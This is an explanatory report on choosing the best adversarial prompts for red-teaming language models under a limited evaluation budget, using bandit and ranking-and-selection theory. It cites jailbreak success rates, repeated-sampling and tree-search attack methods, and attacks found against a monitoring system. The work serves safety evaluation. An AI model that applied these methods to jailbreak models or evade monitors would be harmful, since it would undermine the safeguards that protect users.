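# Selecting the best adversarial prompts from many generated candidates under a limited evaluation budget

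## What does it mean to select adversarial prompts under a budget?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. With a language model, the attack is usually a prompt written to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent, such as leaking private data or helping with fraud. At first people wrote these prompts by hand, but language models now write them too, and they produce far more than any team can test. Each trial uses up part of the evaluation budget, and its result is noisy, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. The team therefore has to decide which prompts to try, how many times to try each, and which to keep. Statisticians met the same problem around 1950 with crop varieties and drug treatments, and machine learning researchers now study it as best-arm identification.

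### From a goal to a chosen prompt

The tester starts with a goal, which is the undesired behaviour they want to elicit. A generator, usually a language model, produces n candidate prompts for that goal. The tester sends one candidate to the target model, which returns a response. A judge (a human, a trained classifier or another language model) scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each pass from candidate to score is one evaluation. The tester repeats this, with the same candidate or others, until the budget runs out, and then selects which candidates to keep.

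The judge's verdict only approximates what the tester wants to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an ideal success criterion, which is roughly the ruling an expert would give using the written policy. Testers rarely have that ruling during a test, so they can select a candidate that the judge counts as a success but the expert would not.

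Developers use the chosen prompts in several ways, most directly to fix the faults they expose. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the failures they found to identify which examples to remove from the training data, how to change the chatbot's standing instructions and which phrases to block. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give training and evaluation as the two uses for such examples. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, the attacks that OpenAI's internal model GPT-Red finds go straight into the training of its other models. A prompt that once worked can also serve as a regression test, a check that an old fault has not come back. The UK's AI Security Institute found a set of attacks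 against OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI used them first to improve the system and then to measure the improvement.

Selected prompts are harder to use for estimating risk. Perez and colleagues point out that if no test case elicits harm, the tester has evidence of low risk, though only for the kind of case tested. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that aims to prove that a failure exists, for which one bad response is enough, from red-teaming that aims at measurement. Selection helps with the first aim but can distort a measurement, since prompts kept because they worked are not a representative sample.

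The same procedure can pick model outputs for human review. In Anthropic's open-source auditing tool Petri, an AI auditor holds many conversations with a target model, a judge model scores each transcript, and researchers read the most concerning ones. Here the candidates are transcripts and the budget is the researchers' time. There is one less source of noise, because a finished transcript is the same on every reading.

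### Noise and cost

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") across these runs. Those figures reflect both chance and the changes in temperature. With temperature fixed at 1.0, the highest value tested, the share was still 13% to 24%, and at temperature 0, where the choice of words should be fixed, it was 5% to 12%. Larsen used plain requests without adversarial rewriting, so the numbers may not carry over to red-team prompts. However, within each model, the requests that got compliance more often were also less stable, which suggests that results for red-team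 prompts vary even more.

The judge also adds noise. In Larsen's experiment, two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled, but most responses were refusals, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one target model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes at temperature 0.

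The choice of goals is a third source of variation. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the goals in a test as a sample from a wider distribution that the tester cares about. The attack success rate (ASR), the observed fraction of successes, then estimates the average success rate over that distribution, and a different sample of goals would change it.

Every evaluation needs at least one call to the target and one verdict. According to *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), evaluating ordinary prompts involves fees per call, seconds of waiting even for a locally run model, daily and monthly usage caps, and, for some tasks, the opinion of a human or a domain expert. Defences multiply the number of evaluations needed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that an attack that works against one combination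 of model and defence may fail against another, so a team that wants to know how vulnerable it is would have to rerun its whole library of attacks for each combination.

### The vocabulary, with an example

Bandit theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning named after slot machines, calls each option an arm and each trial a pull. Shi and colleagues apply these terms to prompts, so a candidate is an arm and an evaluation is a pull. A candidate's success probability p is the chance that one evaluation of it succeeds. The budget T is the total number of evaluations the tester can run. A candidate's gap Δ is the best candidate's success probability minus its own. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) adds the reservoir distribution, which here means the distribution of success probabilities among the prompts that a generator produces.

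Suppose that of every 100 prompts a generator produces, 90 never work, 9 work with probability p = 0.05 on each evaluation, and one works with p = 0.30. These proportions are the reservoir distribution. A tester draws n = 50 candidates and has a budget of T = 200 evaluations, four for each. If the pool contains one strong candidate and a handful of middling ones, the gap of each middling candidate is Δ = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The strong candidate fails all four of its evaluations with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and each middling one has a 19% chance of at least one success, so the tester can easily select the wrong prompt even with a gap this wide.

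The pool may also contain no strong candidate. With 50 draws, that happens with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Drawing more candidates would help, but each would then get fewer evaluations, and with more than 200 the tester could not try them all. Carpentier and Valko call this the arm selection trade-off.

It also affects how one scores the result. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure regret against the best option in the pool, while Carpentier and Valko measure it against the best value the reservoir can yield. If the best prompt in the pool is only middling, a tester who picks it has a regret of zero by the first standard and 0.25 by the second.

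### How low the success rates are

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives a recent sense of scale. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, was first published in June 2026 and later extended. It tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. An open-weight model with its refusals removed served as the attacker and used four families of attack. Two of them, tree search and iterative refinement, revise prompts based on the target's replies. A third rephrases the goal persuasively without feedback, and the fourth applies fixed templates.

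A quick automatic scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five vendors then evaluated every flagged response, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them labeled the response harmful. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged responses in one campaign and 93.8% in another. Across 6,840 responses, the most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% and the strictest 20.0%. Because the strictest judge confirmed so few, the four-of-five rule in practice nearly requires the other four to agree.

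These are the confirmed successes as a share of attempts:

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

For the two families that all three models faced, the rates range from 0.42% to just under 9%. An attempt in this table is one run of an attack on one goal. In the search families, one run can include many calls to the target, so the rate per prompt is even lower. An attempt in the persuasion row is the closest to what this report means by a single evaluation.

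The figures have several limitations. The panel did not review harmful responses that the quick scorer missed, so the rates are lower bounds. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model than the other two did, which makes the targets harder to compare. The comparison also depends on the judging rule. If one harmful verdict out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would look slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%, over the two shared families), but under unanimity it looks much stronger (1.37% against 4.11%). Empty replies count as failed attacks, and Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of attempts.

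The choice of goals makes a larger difference than any of these. Against Fable 5.1, the two shared families together succeeded on 8.19% of all attempts, but on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and only about 1% of those about privacy. Attempts about exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. The probability of success therefore depends on the goal and the target as well as the prompt. Budgets also limit what can be tested at this scale. Franco gave up on iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 after the credits ran out during the first attempt.

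### What low rates do to a comparison

A candidate that succeeds with probability p = 0.01, which is within the range Franco found, has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing all 100 evaluations. At p = 0.0042, the lowest rate for the persuasion family, the chance is about 66%. The problem goes away only near the top of the range, where a candidate with p = 0.0875 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing all 100.

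If a candidate with p = 0.01 and another with p = 0.02 each get 100 evaluations, the second records more successes about 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time and records fewer 18% of the time. To rank them correctly 95% of the time, a tester needs roughly 800 evaluations of each, by the usual normal approximation. Audibert and colleagues cite the general rule that telling two options apart takes a number of samples of order 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between them, which would be 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. Fewer are needed here because the count of a rare event varies less than the count of heads in coin tosses. Even so, evaluating each of 200 candidates 800 times would take 160,000 evaluations for a single goal and a single target.

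Franco's rates are hard to use in this arithmetic because they are averages over thousands of goals and prompts, and an average of 3% can arise in very different ways. Every prompt might work 3% of the time, or 3 prompts in 100 might always work and the rest never, in which case one evaluation of each would be enough to find the ones that work. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this spread can change while the average stays steady. They sampled repeated responses to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models. As the temperature rose, the average success rate stayed near 20%, except at the very top of the range, but the success probabilities of the individual requests spread out. Many fell, and more of them moved from practically zero to slightly above it. The difficulty of selection depends on this spread, called the reservoir distribution, which a published average does not reveal.

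### Two lines of descent

Statistical work on selecting the best option began with field trials and medicine. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to Edward Paulson, who in 1949 asked which of several treatments is best once a test has shown that they differ. Robert Bechhofer made the question workable in 1954. No fixed level of confidence in picking the better of two options is attainable when they are almost equally good, so Bechhofer had the experimenter name the smallest difference worth detecting and asked for a guarantee only where the best option leads by at least that much.

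Experiments in those days were slow and ran in batches. From the 1990s, computer simulation made samples easy enough to collect one at a time, and procedures began to adapt as results came in. The classic procedures handled fewer than about 500 options, and statisticians have since worked on problems with many thousands. Hong and colleagues classify procedures by what the experimenter holds fixed. A fixed-precision procedure takes as many samples as it needs to reach a set level of confidence. A fixed-budget procedure, the kind that applies to red-teaming under a budget, makes the best selection it can from a given number of samples.

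Bandit theory has the same origins, but for a long time it focused on earning as much as possible while learning. That aim suits a doctor whose trial patients also need the cure. Audibert and colleagues contrast this with a cosmetics firm that tests products before selling them and cares only about the quality of the one it finally chooses. Best-arm identification is the bandit version of the firm's problem. Red-teamers face the same problem, since a failed evaluation uses up some of the budget but does no other harm. Best-arm identification also suits verdicts of 0 or 1, because it needs only bounded measurements or something similar, whereas ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed ones.

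Automated red-teaming began without selecting prompts under a budget. Perez and colleagues had one language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, collected the chatbot's reply to each, and ran a classifier over all the replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. Since they scored every test case, they did not have to choose which ones to evaluate. A single reply can show that a question is able to elicit an offensive answer, but not whether it does so nearly always or one time in fifty.

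The two lines of research have met only recently. In 2024, Shi and colleagues observed that work on finding good prompts had mostly focused on generating candidates and had hardly studied how to choose among them, so they applied fixed-budget best-arm identification to that choice. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, January 2026) draws on more than 100 papers that combine the two subjects, and it classifies prompt selection as a separate category. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* followed in October. It uses a fixed library of 30 attacks and allows up to five attempts per goal, aiming for at least one to succeed. Shi and colleagues instead look for the single prompt with the highest average score over all the inputs of a task. A method that is good at one of these objectives may not be good at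 the other.

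## What should count as the best prompt?

Two testers with the same evaluation results can disagree about which prompt is best because they need it for different things. One wants a prompt that usually works, to use as a regression test, while the other wants to know whether an attacker with fifty tries would ever succeed. Each aim has its own scoring formula, and the candidate that ranks first under one can rank far lower under another.

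### Four aims

Here p(g) is a candidate's success probability on goal g, which depends on the goal because the same attack can work far better on some goals than on others. E is the average over the goals the tester cares about and over any randomness in the scores.

| Aim | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Highest mean success probability | E[p(g)] |
| At least one success within K attempts | E[1 − (1 − p(g))ᴷ] |
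| The single most severe response | E[largest of K severity scores X] |
| A varied set of strong prompts | E[1 − product of (1 − p(g)) over the prompts in the set] |

The mean success probability is the chance that a single evaluation succeeds on a goal picked at random. The formula for success within K attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that p(g) does not change between them.

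Measuring severity requires a judge that gives grades instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scale, from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, where r is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if not, and s and c grade how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5.

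The formula for a set measures how often at least one prompt works when each is tried once. A near copy of a strong prompt already in the set adds little to this rate, while a weaker prompt that works on goals where the others fail can add a lot.

### One set of results, two winners

Suppose prompt A succeeds 30% of the time on a third of the goals and never on the rest, while prompt B succeeds 6% of the time on every goal. With one attempt per goal (K = 1), A is better because its mean success rate is 10%, compared with 6% for B. With 50 attempts per goal, B is better because it is expected to succeed at least once on 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95.5%, of the goals, while A can't exceed 33.3%.

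| Attempts per goal (K) | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 6 | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 95.5% |

The leading prompt changes between five and six attempts, because further attempts with A add very little on a goal where it has probably already succeeded and nothing on the other goals. If there were only one goal, the two aims would always rank prompts the same way, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ rises whenever p does.

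The ranking of real attacks can reverse in the same way. On the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a method that repeatedly rephrases the request beat a fixed template by 32 percentage points when the method could collect up to 25 responses per goal and the template only one. With both limited to five responses, the rephrasing method trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the number of separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

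### One response against 392

Published comparisons often set a success rate for one attempt beside a rate for many. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of Llama 2 13B Chat by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 0.31 and another 0.89. The lower-scoring method altered each request and took one response. The other left each request unchanged and sampled 392 responses, 8 under each of 49 sampler settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to evaluate. Having the judge also choose the response made only a modest difference, so 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded.

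If a request succeeds with probability 0.01 per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The higher-scoring method could therefore have reached 0.89 even if the model had refused about 99 times in 100. The two scores estimate different quantities, so comparing them does not show which method is better. The method that altered the requests built 500 versions of each and used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count a request as a success if any of 392 of those versions succeeded.

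They ran their own version of this experiment on two Llama 2 chat models to find out how much of the advantage came from repetition. They sampled 49 responses to each request under every setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, where the original range had stopped at 1.0. On the larger model, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature even where the single-attempt success rate stayed flat. On the smaller model, the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably, so the sampler settings seem to have had some effect there apart from repetition.

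The increase came from the wider spread of success probabilities at higher temperatures. If one request's success probability rises from 0 to 0.02 while another's falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the mean stays the same. Over 49 responses, however, the first request's chance of at least one success rises from 0 to 63%, while the second's barely changes.

Chouldechova and colleagues also compared plain repetition with a larger set of attacks. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries per request, against a baseline of one response to each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 unmodified requests at temperature 2.0, 83% of the requests yielded at least one success. The two studies used different judges,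 so these figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also hardly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, for example, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade. Even so, an attack that needs 50 tries should beat 50 tries of the plain request, and many of these methods apparently did not.

The effect also occurs at less extreme temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on 50 other requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models. With one response to each plain request, none succeeded. With 100 responses to each, the result depended heavily on the judge. At least one response succeeded for 50% of requests when a language model graded the answers against the StrongREJECT criteria, and for 100% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent.

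A developer can avoid the confusion by publishing both rates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and a "break rate", the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but the automated search broke fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, compared with most of those in areas such as cyber attacks and influence operations. The rate per attempt alone would have made these domains look more alike than they are.

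### Finding a success and returning it

A search that tries many prompts and returns one may never find a prompt that works, or it may find one but return a prompt that doesn't. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measure these failures separately in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They used a tree search, which branches out from each surviving prompt and keeps only the best-scoring ones, with at most 12 queries to the target per goal. The any-leaf success rate is the share of runs in which at least one prompt in the tree succeeded. The deploy success rate is the share in which the returned prompt succeeded. If only one of 12 prompts works and the search returns a different one, the run counts only towards the any-leaf rate.

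Two scores guided the search. One was a judge's rating of the response. The other was the probability that the target would begin a harmful reply, estimated from its most likely next words. There were 120 runs for each target.

| Target model | Judge steers and selects: any-leaf and deploy | Probability score steers and selects: any-leaf | Probability score steers and selects: deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
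| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

The probability score did better than the alternative on three of the four targets when measured by the any-leaf rate, but worse on all four when measured by the deploy rate. With this score, the search against DeepSeek-R1 found a successful prompt in 73.3% of runs but returned one in only 31.7%, so it failed to return a successful prompt in more than half of the runs that found one. The difference between the two rates measures the quality of selection separately from the quality of the search.

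When the probability score guided the search and the judge made only the final choice, the deploy rate rose to equal the any-leaf rate on every target. This was guaranteed because the same judge defined success, so it does not show that a human expert would have agreed with the judge's picks.

The probability score was a reasonable predictor in general. In a separate test on 30 goals and 18 templates, its rank correlation with the measured success rate was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the target. A score can evidently rank prompts fairly well over a wide range and still miss the best of the few that remain at the end. The loss also appeared with a search that refines one prompt at a time. Against DeepSeek-R1, for example, that search found a success in 46.2% of runs but returned one in only 27.5%.

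### The largest value seen

A tester who wants the single most severe response cares only about the highest score, however poor the others are. Bandit theorists call this the extreme bandit problem. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper they first presented in 2014, define the extreme regret of a policy over T evaluations as

maxᵢ E[max Xᵢ,ₜ] − E[max X_I(t),ₜ]

where the inner maximum runs over t = 1 to T, Xᵢ,ₜ is the score of candidate i at evaluation t, and I(t) is the candidate that the policy evaluates at that point. The first term is the highest score to expect from spending the whole budget on the best single candidate, and the second is the highest score to expect from what the policy actually does.

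Carpentier and Valko had in mind problems where the values have no upper limit, such as finding a compromised computer by its bursts of traffic. In these problems, how often a source produces very large values (the tail of its distribution) matters more than its mean. Suppose the chance of a value above x is about C/x^α when x is large, so that a smaller α means a heavier tail. According to *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017), the expected maximum of T draws is then close to (TC)^(1/α) times a constant that depends on α, so with enough draws the source with the smallest α has the highest expected maximum. For example, take two sources that follow the C/x^α form exactly, one with α = 2 and a mean of 10, and the other with α = 1.5 and a mean of 3. After 100 draws, the expected maximum is about 89 for the first and 58 for the second. After 10,000 draws, it is about 890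 for the first and 1,240 for the second.

*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) compares the tails of sources using the quantile of maxima, or QoMax, which is less sensitive to a single extreme value than the largest value seen from each source. QoMax splits the observations from a source into batches, takes the maximum of each batch, and then takes the median (or another quantile) of those maxima. Suppose one source has a dominant tail, meaning that it exceeds every high enough threshold more often than any other source by at least some fixed factor. Once the batches are large enough, the probability that QoMax ranks another source above it falls exponentially with the number of batches.

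Two algorithms build on this. QoMax-ETC samples every source equally and then commits to the one with the highest QoMax. Its extreme regret goes to zero as T grows, provided that the batches get larger, their number grows faster than log T, and the maximum does not grow too fast. QoMax-SDA does not require T in advance. Its regret goes to zero when the tails fall off exponentially. With heavier tails like those above, Baudry and colleagues prove only that the regret becomes negligible relative to the maximum the best source would reach. In a simulation with five heavy-tailed sources and 50,000 draws, QoMax-SDA drew from the best source at least 20,000 times in 99% of runs. An earlier algorithm, MaxMedian, drew from that source fewer than 35 times in at least a quarter of runs.

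All this assumes that values have no upper limit, but a judge's score has one. If verdicts are 0 or 1, the largest value seen reaches 1 at the first success and cannot improve. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, point out that when values are bounded, any policy that keeps returning to every candidate drives its extreme regret to zero, so that guarantee means very little. They propose instead to count how many times more evaluations a policy needs to match the best single candidate. For any policy choosing among n candidates, there are cases in which this number is about n, which is no better than trying the candidates in rotation.

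A better result may be possible with graded scores. *Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) introduces MaxUCB, an algorithm for bounded scores that cluster near their maximum, as they do in tuning machine learning models. At each step, MaxUCB adds a bonus to each candidate's best score so far and evaluates the candidate with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a candidate is evaluated more often. The proof requires continuous scores and one candidate whose expected maximum is clearly above the rest. StrongREJECT scores take only nine values, and several prompts may reach the top one, so the proof probably does not apply to red-teaming as it stands.

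### Why a set can beat its best member

Nishihara and colleagues also show that the best plan may use more than one candidate. In their example, restated in terms of scores, one candidate always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two evaluations, the expected maximum score is 0.5 if both go to the first candidate, 0.44 if both go to the second, and 0.625 if each candidate gets one.

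The same is true of prompts A and B. With five attempts per goal, A alone succeeds on 27.7% of goals and B alone on 26.6%, but two attempts with A followed by three with B succeed on 31%. If A has failed twice on a goal, it probably never works on that goal, so B is more likely to succeed on the next attempt.

Picking the prompts with the highest individual means can therefore produce a poor set. Suppose the tester has a near copy of A that works on the same goals, and a prompt C that succeeds 24% of the time on a different third of the goals. The copy has a higher mean than C, 10% against 8%. But with ten attempts per prompt, A and its copy together succeed on 33% of goals, while A and C together succeed on 64%.

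Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between two success rates. The first is the share of goals on which at least one prompt succeeds, and the second is the success rate of the single prompt that does best across all the goals. When both come from the same results, the first is never lower than the second. Both tend to rise as the pool of prompts grows. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for each.

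Kapoor and colleagues found gains of this kind from combining searches. Against DeepSeek-R1, the judge-guided and probability-guided searches both succeeded in 55.8% of paired runs, only the judge-guided one in 8.3%, and only the probability-guided one in 17.5%. At least one search succeeded in 81.7% of the pairs, but running both took twice as many evaluations as running either alone, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

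Variety can also mean different routes to the same goal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares language models that repeatedly attacked one deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of runs but never reused stolen credentials, so it could miss attacks that move from one service to another. GPT-4o-mini fully exploited it in only 56% of runs, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it more useful to a defender who wants to find every weakness.

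### The first success and the reliable prompt

A tester who only needs to show that a failure exists can try candidates in any sensible order and stop when one works, without ranking them. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* scores this kind of search by the share of cases that succeed within the budget and by the average number of attempts, counting a failed case as the full budget. With a limit of 50 attempts, prompt A would average about 34 and prompt B about 16.

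If the results of past attempts are on file, the tester can estimate the cost of a search without running it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses the fact that when s of M stored attempts succeeded, the first success in a random ordering comes, on average, at position (M + 1)/(s + 1). With 4 successes in 100, that is about the 20th attempt. The figure describes a real search only if the attempts were genuinely different. In one of the paper's experiments the stored responses turned out to be one attempt repeated, and the recommended check is simply to count the distinct responses. (Predicting success at larger numbers of attempts than anyone has run requires a model of how p varies between goals, often a Beta distribution.)

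A first success is weak evidence that a prompt is reliable, since candidates with p = 0.05 and p = 0.9 can both produce one. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a prompt counts only if all k evaluations succeed, which happens with probability pᵏ. At k = 10, a prompt needs p of about 0.93 to have a 50% chance of passing, so the test would reject nearly every prompt at the success rates that Franco found.

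Monteuuis and colleagues applied the rule to both the judge and the target. When they asked the judge for ten verdicts instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness, not the target's. When they instead resubmitted each prompt to the target during the attack and kept only those that worked ten times out of ten, the share that later passed ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 points. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so a single prompt changes these rates by 10 points.

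A ranks ahead of B again if a prompt has to succeed repeatedly. On a goal picked at random, two attempts in a row both succeed 3% of the time with A and 0.36% of the time with B. Repeatability matters for regression tests, where the tester has to judge whether a prompt stopped working because the fault was fixed or just failed by chance. On a goal where A used to work, nine failures in a row would be less than 5% likely if nothing had changed. With B, it would take 49 failures in a row to reach that threshold.

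## How should a fixed budget be divided among a fixed set of candidates?

Suppose the tester wants the candidate with the highest mean success probability and has enough budget to evaluate every candidate several times. A few evaluations are often enough to identify a weak candidate. It may therefore be better to drop weak candidates along the way and use the remaining evaluations on the rest than to evaluate all candidates equally often and pick the one with the highest observed success rate.

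### Dividing 3,840 evaluations among 64 candidates

Uniform allocation divides a budget of T evaluations equally among n candidates, so 64 candidates and a budget of 3,840 give 60 evaluations each. Audibert and colleagues point out that this is the best plan for two candidates. With three or more, it keeps evaluating candidates that have already fallen far behind.

Their alternative, successive rejects, runs in n − 1 phases. In each phase the tester evaluates all the remaining candidates equally and then drops the one with the lowest success rate so far. By the end of phase k, each remaining candidate has had

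The number of evaluations is (T − n) / (L × (n + 1 − k)), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

In the example L is about 4.24. The first candidate to go has had 14 evaluations, and the last two have had 445 each.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which drops half of the remaining candidates after each round. It splits the budget equally between log₂ n rounds (rounded up), where n is the initial number of candidates. Here that gives six rounds of 640 evaluations. Each remaining candidate gets 10 evaluations in the first round, then 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 in the later rounds. The table shows the total number of evaluations each remaining candidate has had before each cut.

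| Candidates remaining | Uniform | Successive rejects | Sequential halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60 | 14 | 10 |
| 32 | 60 | 28 | 30 |
| 16 | 60 | 56 | 70 |
| 8 | 60 | 112 | 150 |
| 4 | 60 | 223 | 310 |
| 2 | 60 | 445 | 630 |

After s evaluations, a candidate's observed success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/s), where p is its true success rate. For a finalist with p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.059 under uniform allocation, 0.022 under successive rejects and 0.018 under sequential halving. If the other finalist has p = 0.25, the observed rates rank the two correctly about 73% of the time after 60 evaluations of each, and about 98% of the time after 630 of each.

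These figures assume that the tester keeps the results of earlier rounds. A tester who counted only the last round would have 320 evaluations per finalist and a standard error of 0.026. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) describes a variant that keeps all results and compares all the candidates again at the end, so a candidate dropped early can still win.

Both elimination rules also suit testers, who send many prompts to the target at once. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives theoretical evidence that, under practical conditions, running sequential halving in fixed-size batches does not reduce its performance.

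### Why rules that maximise reward do badly here

The best-known bandit rule for earning as much as possible while learning is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. After s evaluations of a candidate, UCB gives it the score

observed success rate + √(a/s)

and always evaluates the candidate with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for candidates that the tester knows little about. In the usual version, a grows like log T. A candidate with gap Δ then gets roughly a/Δ² evaluations, and the apparent best gets all the others.

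That is sensible if every success has value, but a tester gains little from repeatedly confirming that the leader is good. The tester needs to know whether the leader is better than the runner-up. Suppose two candidates have p = 0.3 and p = 0.2, and the tester spends 3,600 evaluations on the better one and 240 on the other. The standard error of the difference between their observed rates is 0.027, compared with 0.014 if each had received 1,920 evaluations. The rule may also rarely return to the best candidate if that candidate starts with a run of bad luck.

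Audibert and colleagues cite a general result that if a rule's total loss during testing grows no faster than log T, the regret of its final choice can shrink no faster than some power of 1/T. Rules designed for the final choice can make that regret shrink exponentially.

UCB-E, which they propose, is UCB with much more exploration. The bonus parameter a now grows in proportion to T, and the best value they could prove is

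a = (25/36) × (T − n)/H

where H measures how hard the pool is. The tester does not know H. If the tester overestimates it, a is too small and an unlucky best candidate may never get a second chance. If the tester underestimates it, a is too large and the rule comes close to uniform allocation. Audibert and colleagues also tried estimating the difficulty as the results came in. This version beat successive rejects in all their simulations, but they could not prove that it works in general.

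### How hard a pool is

Telling two candidates apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² evaluations, so a natural measure of difficulty adds this up over all the candidates that are not the best:

H = sum of 1/Δᵢ²

A second measure, H₂, is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² for i from 2 to n, where i is a candidate's rank from best to worst. The two measures differ by at most a factor of order log n.

In an example pool of 64 candidates, the best has p = 0.30, three have p = 0.20 and sixty have p = 0.05. The three close rivals contribute 100 each to H and the sixty weak ones contribute 16 each, so H = 1,260. H₂ is 64 × 16 = 1,024. For uniform allocation, the relevant quantity is n divided by the square of the smallest gap, or 64 / 0.10² = 6,400, because uniform allocation treats every candidate as equally hard to rule out as the closest rival. If all 63 rivals had p = 0.20, H and H₂ would also be about 6,400,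 and by these measures adaptive allocation would offer no benefit beyond constant factors.

The known upper bounds on the probability of choosing the wrong candidate all fall exponentially with the budget:

| Rule | Bound on the probability of error |
|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | about exp(−c × T × (smallest Δ)²/n), for some constant c |
| UCB-E, tuned with the true H | 2Tn × exp(−(T − n)/(18H)) |
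| Successive rejects | n(n − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − n)/(L × H₂)) |
| Sequential halving | 3 log₂ n × exp(−T/(8H₂ × log₂ n)) |

In the bound for UCB-E, H includes the smallest gap twice. *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2017) compares the bounds for two elimination rules, successive rejects and sequential halving. With 64 candidates, the factor in front is 2,016 for successive rejects and 18 for sequential halving.

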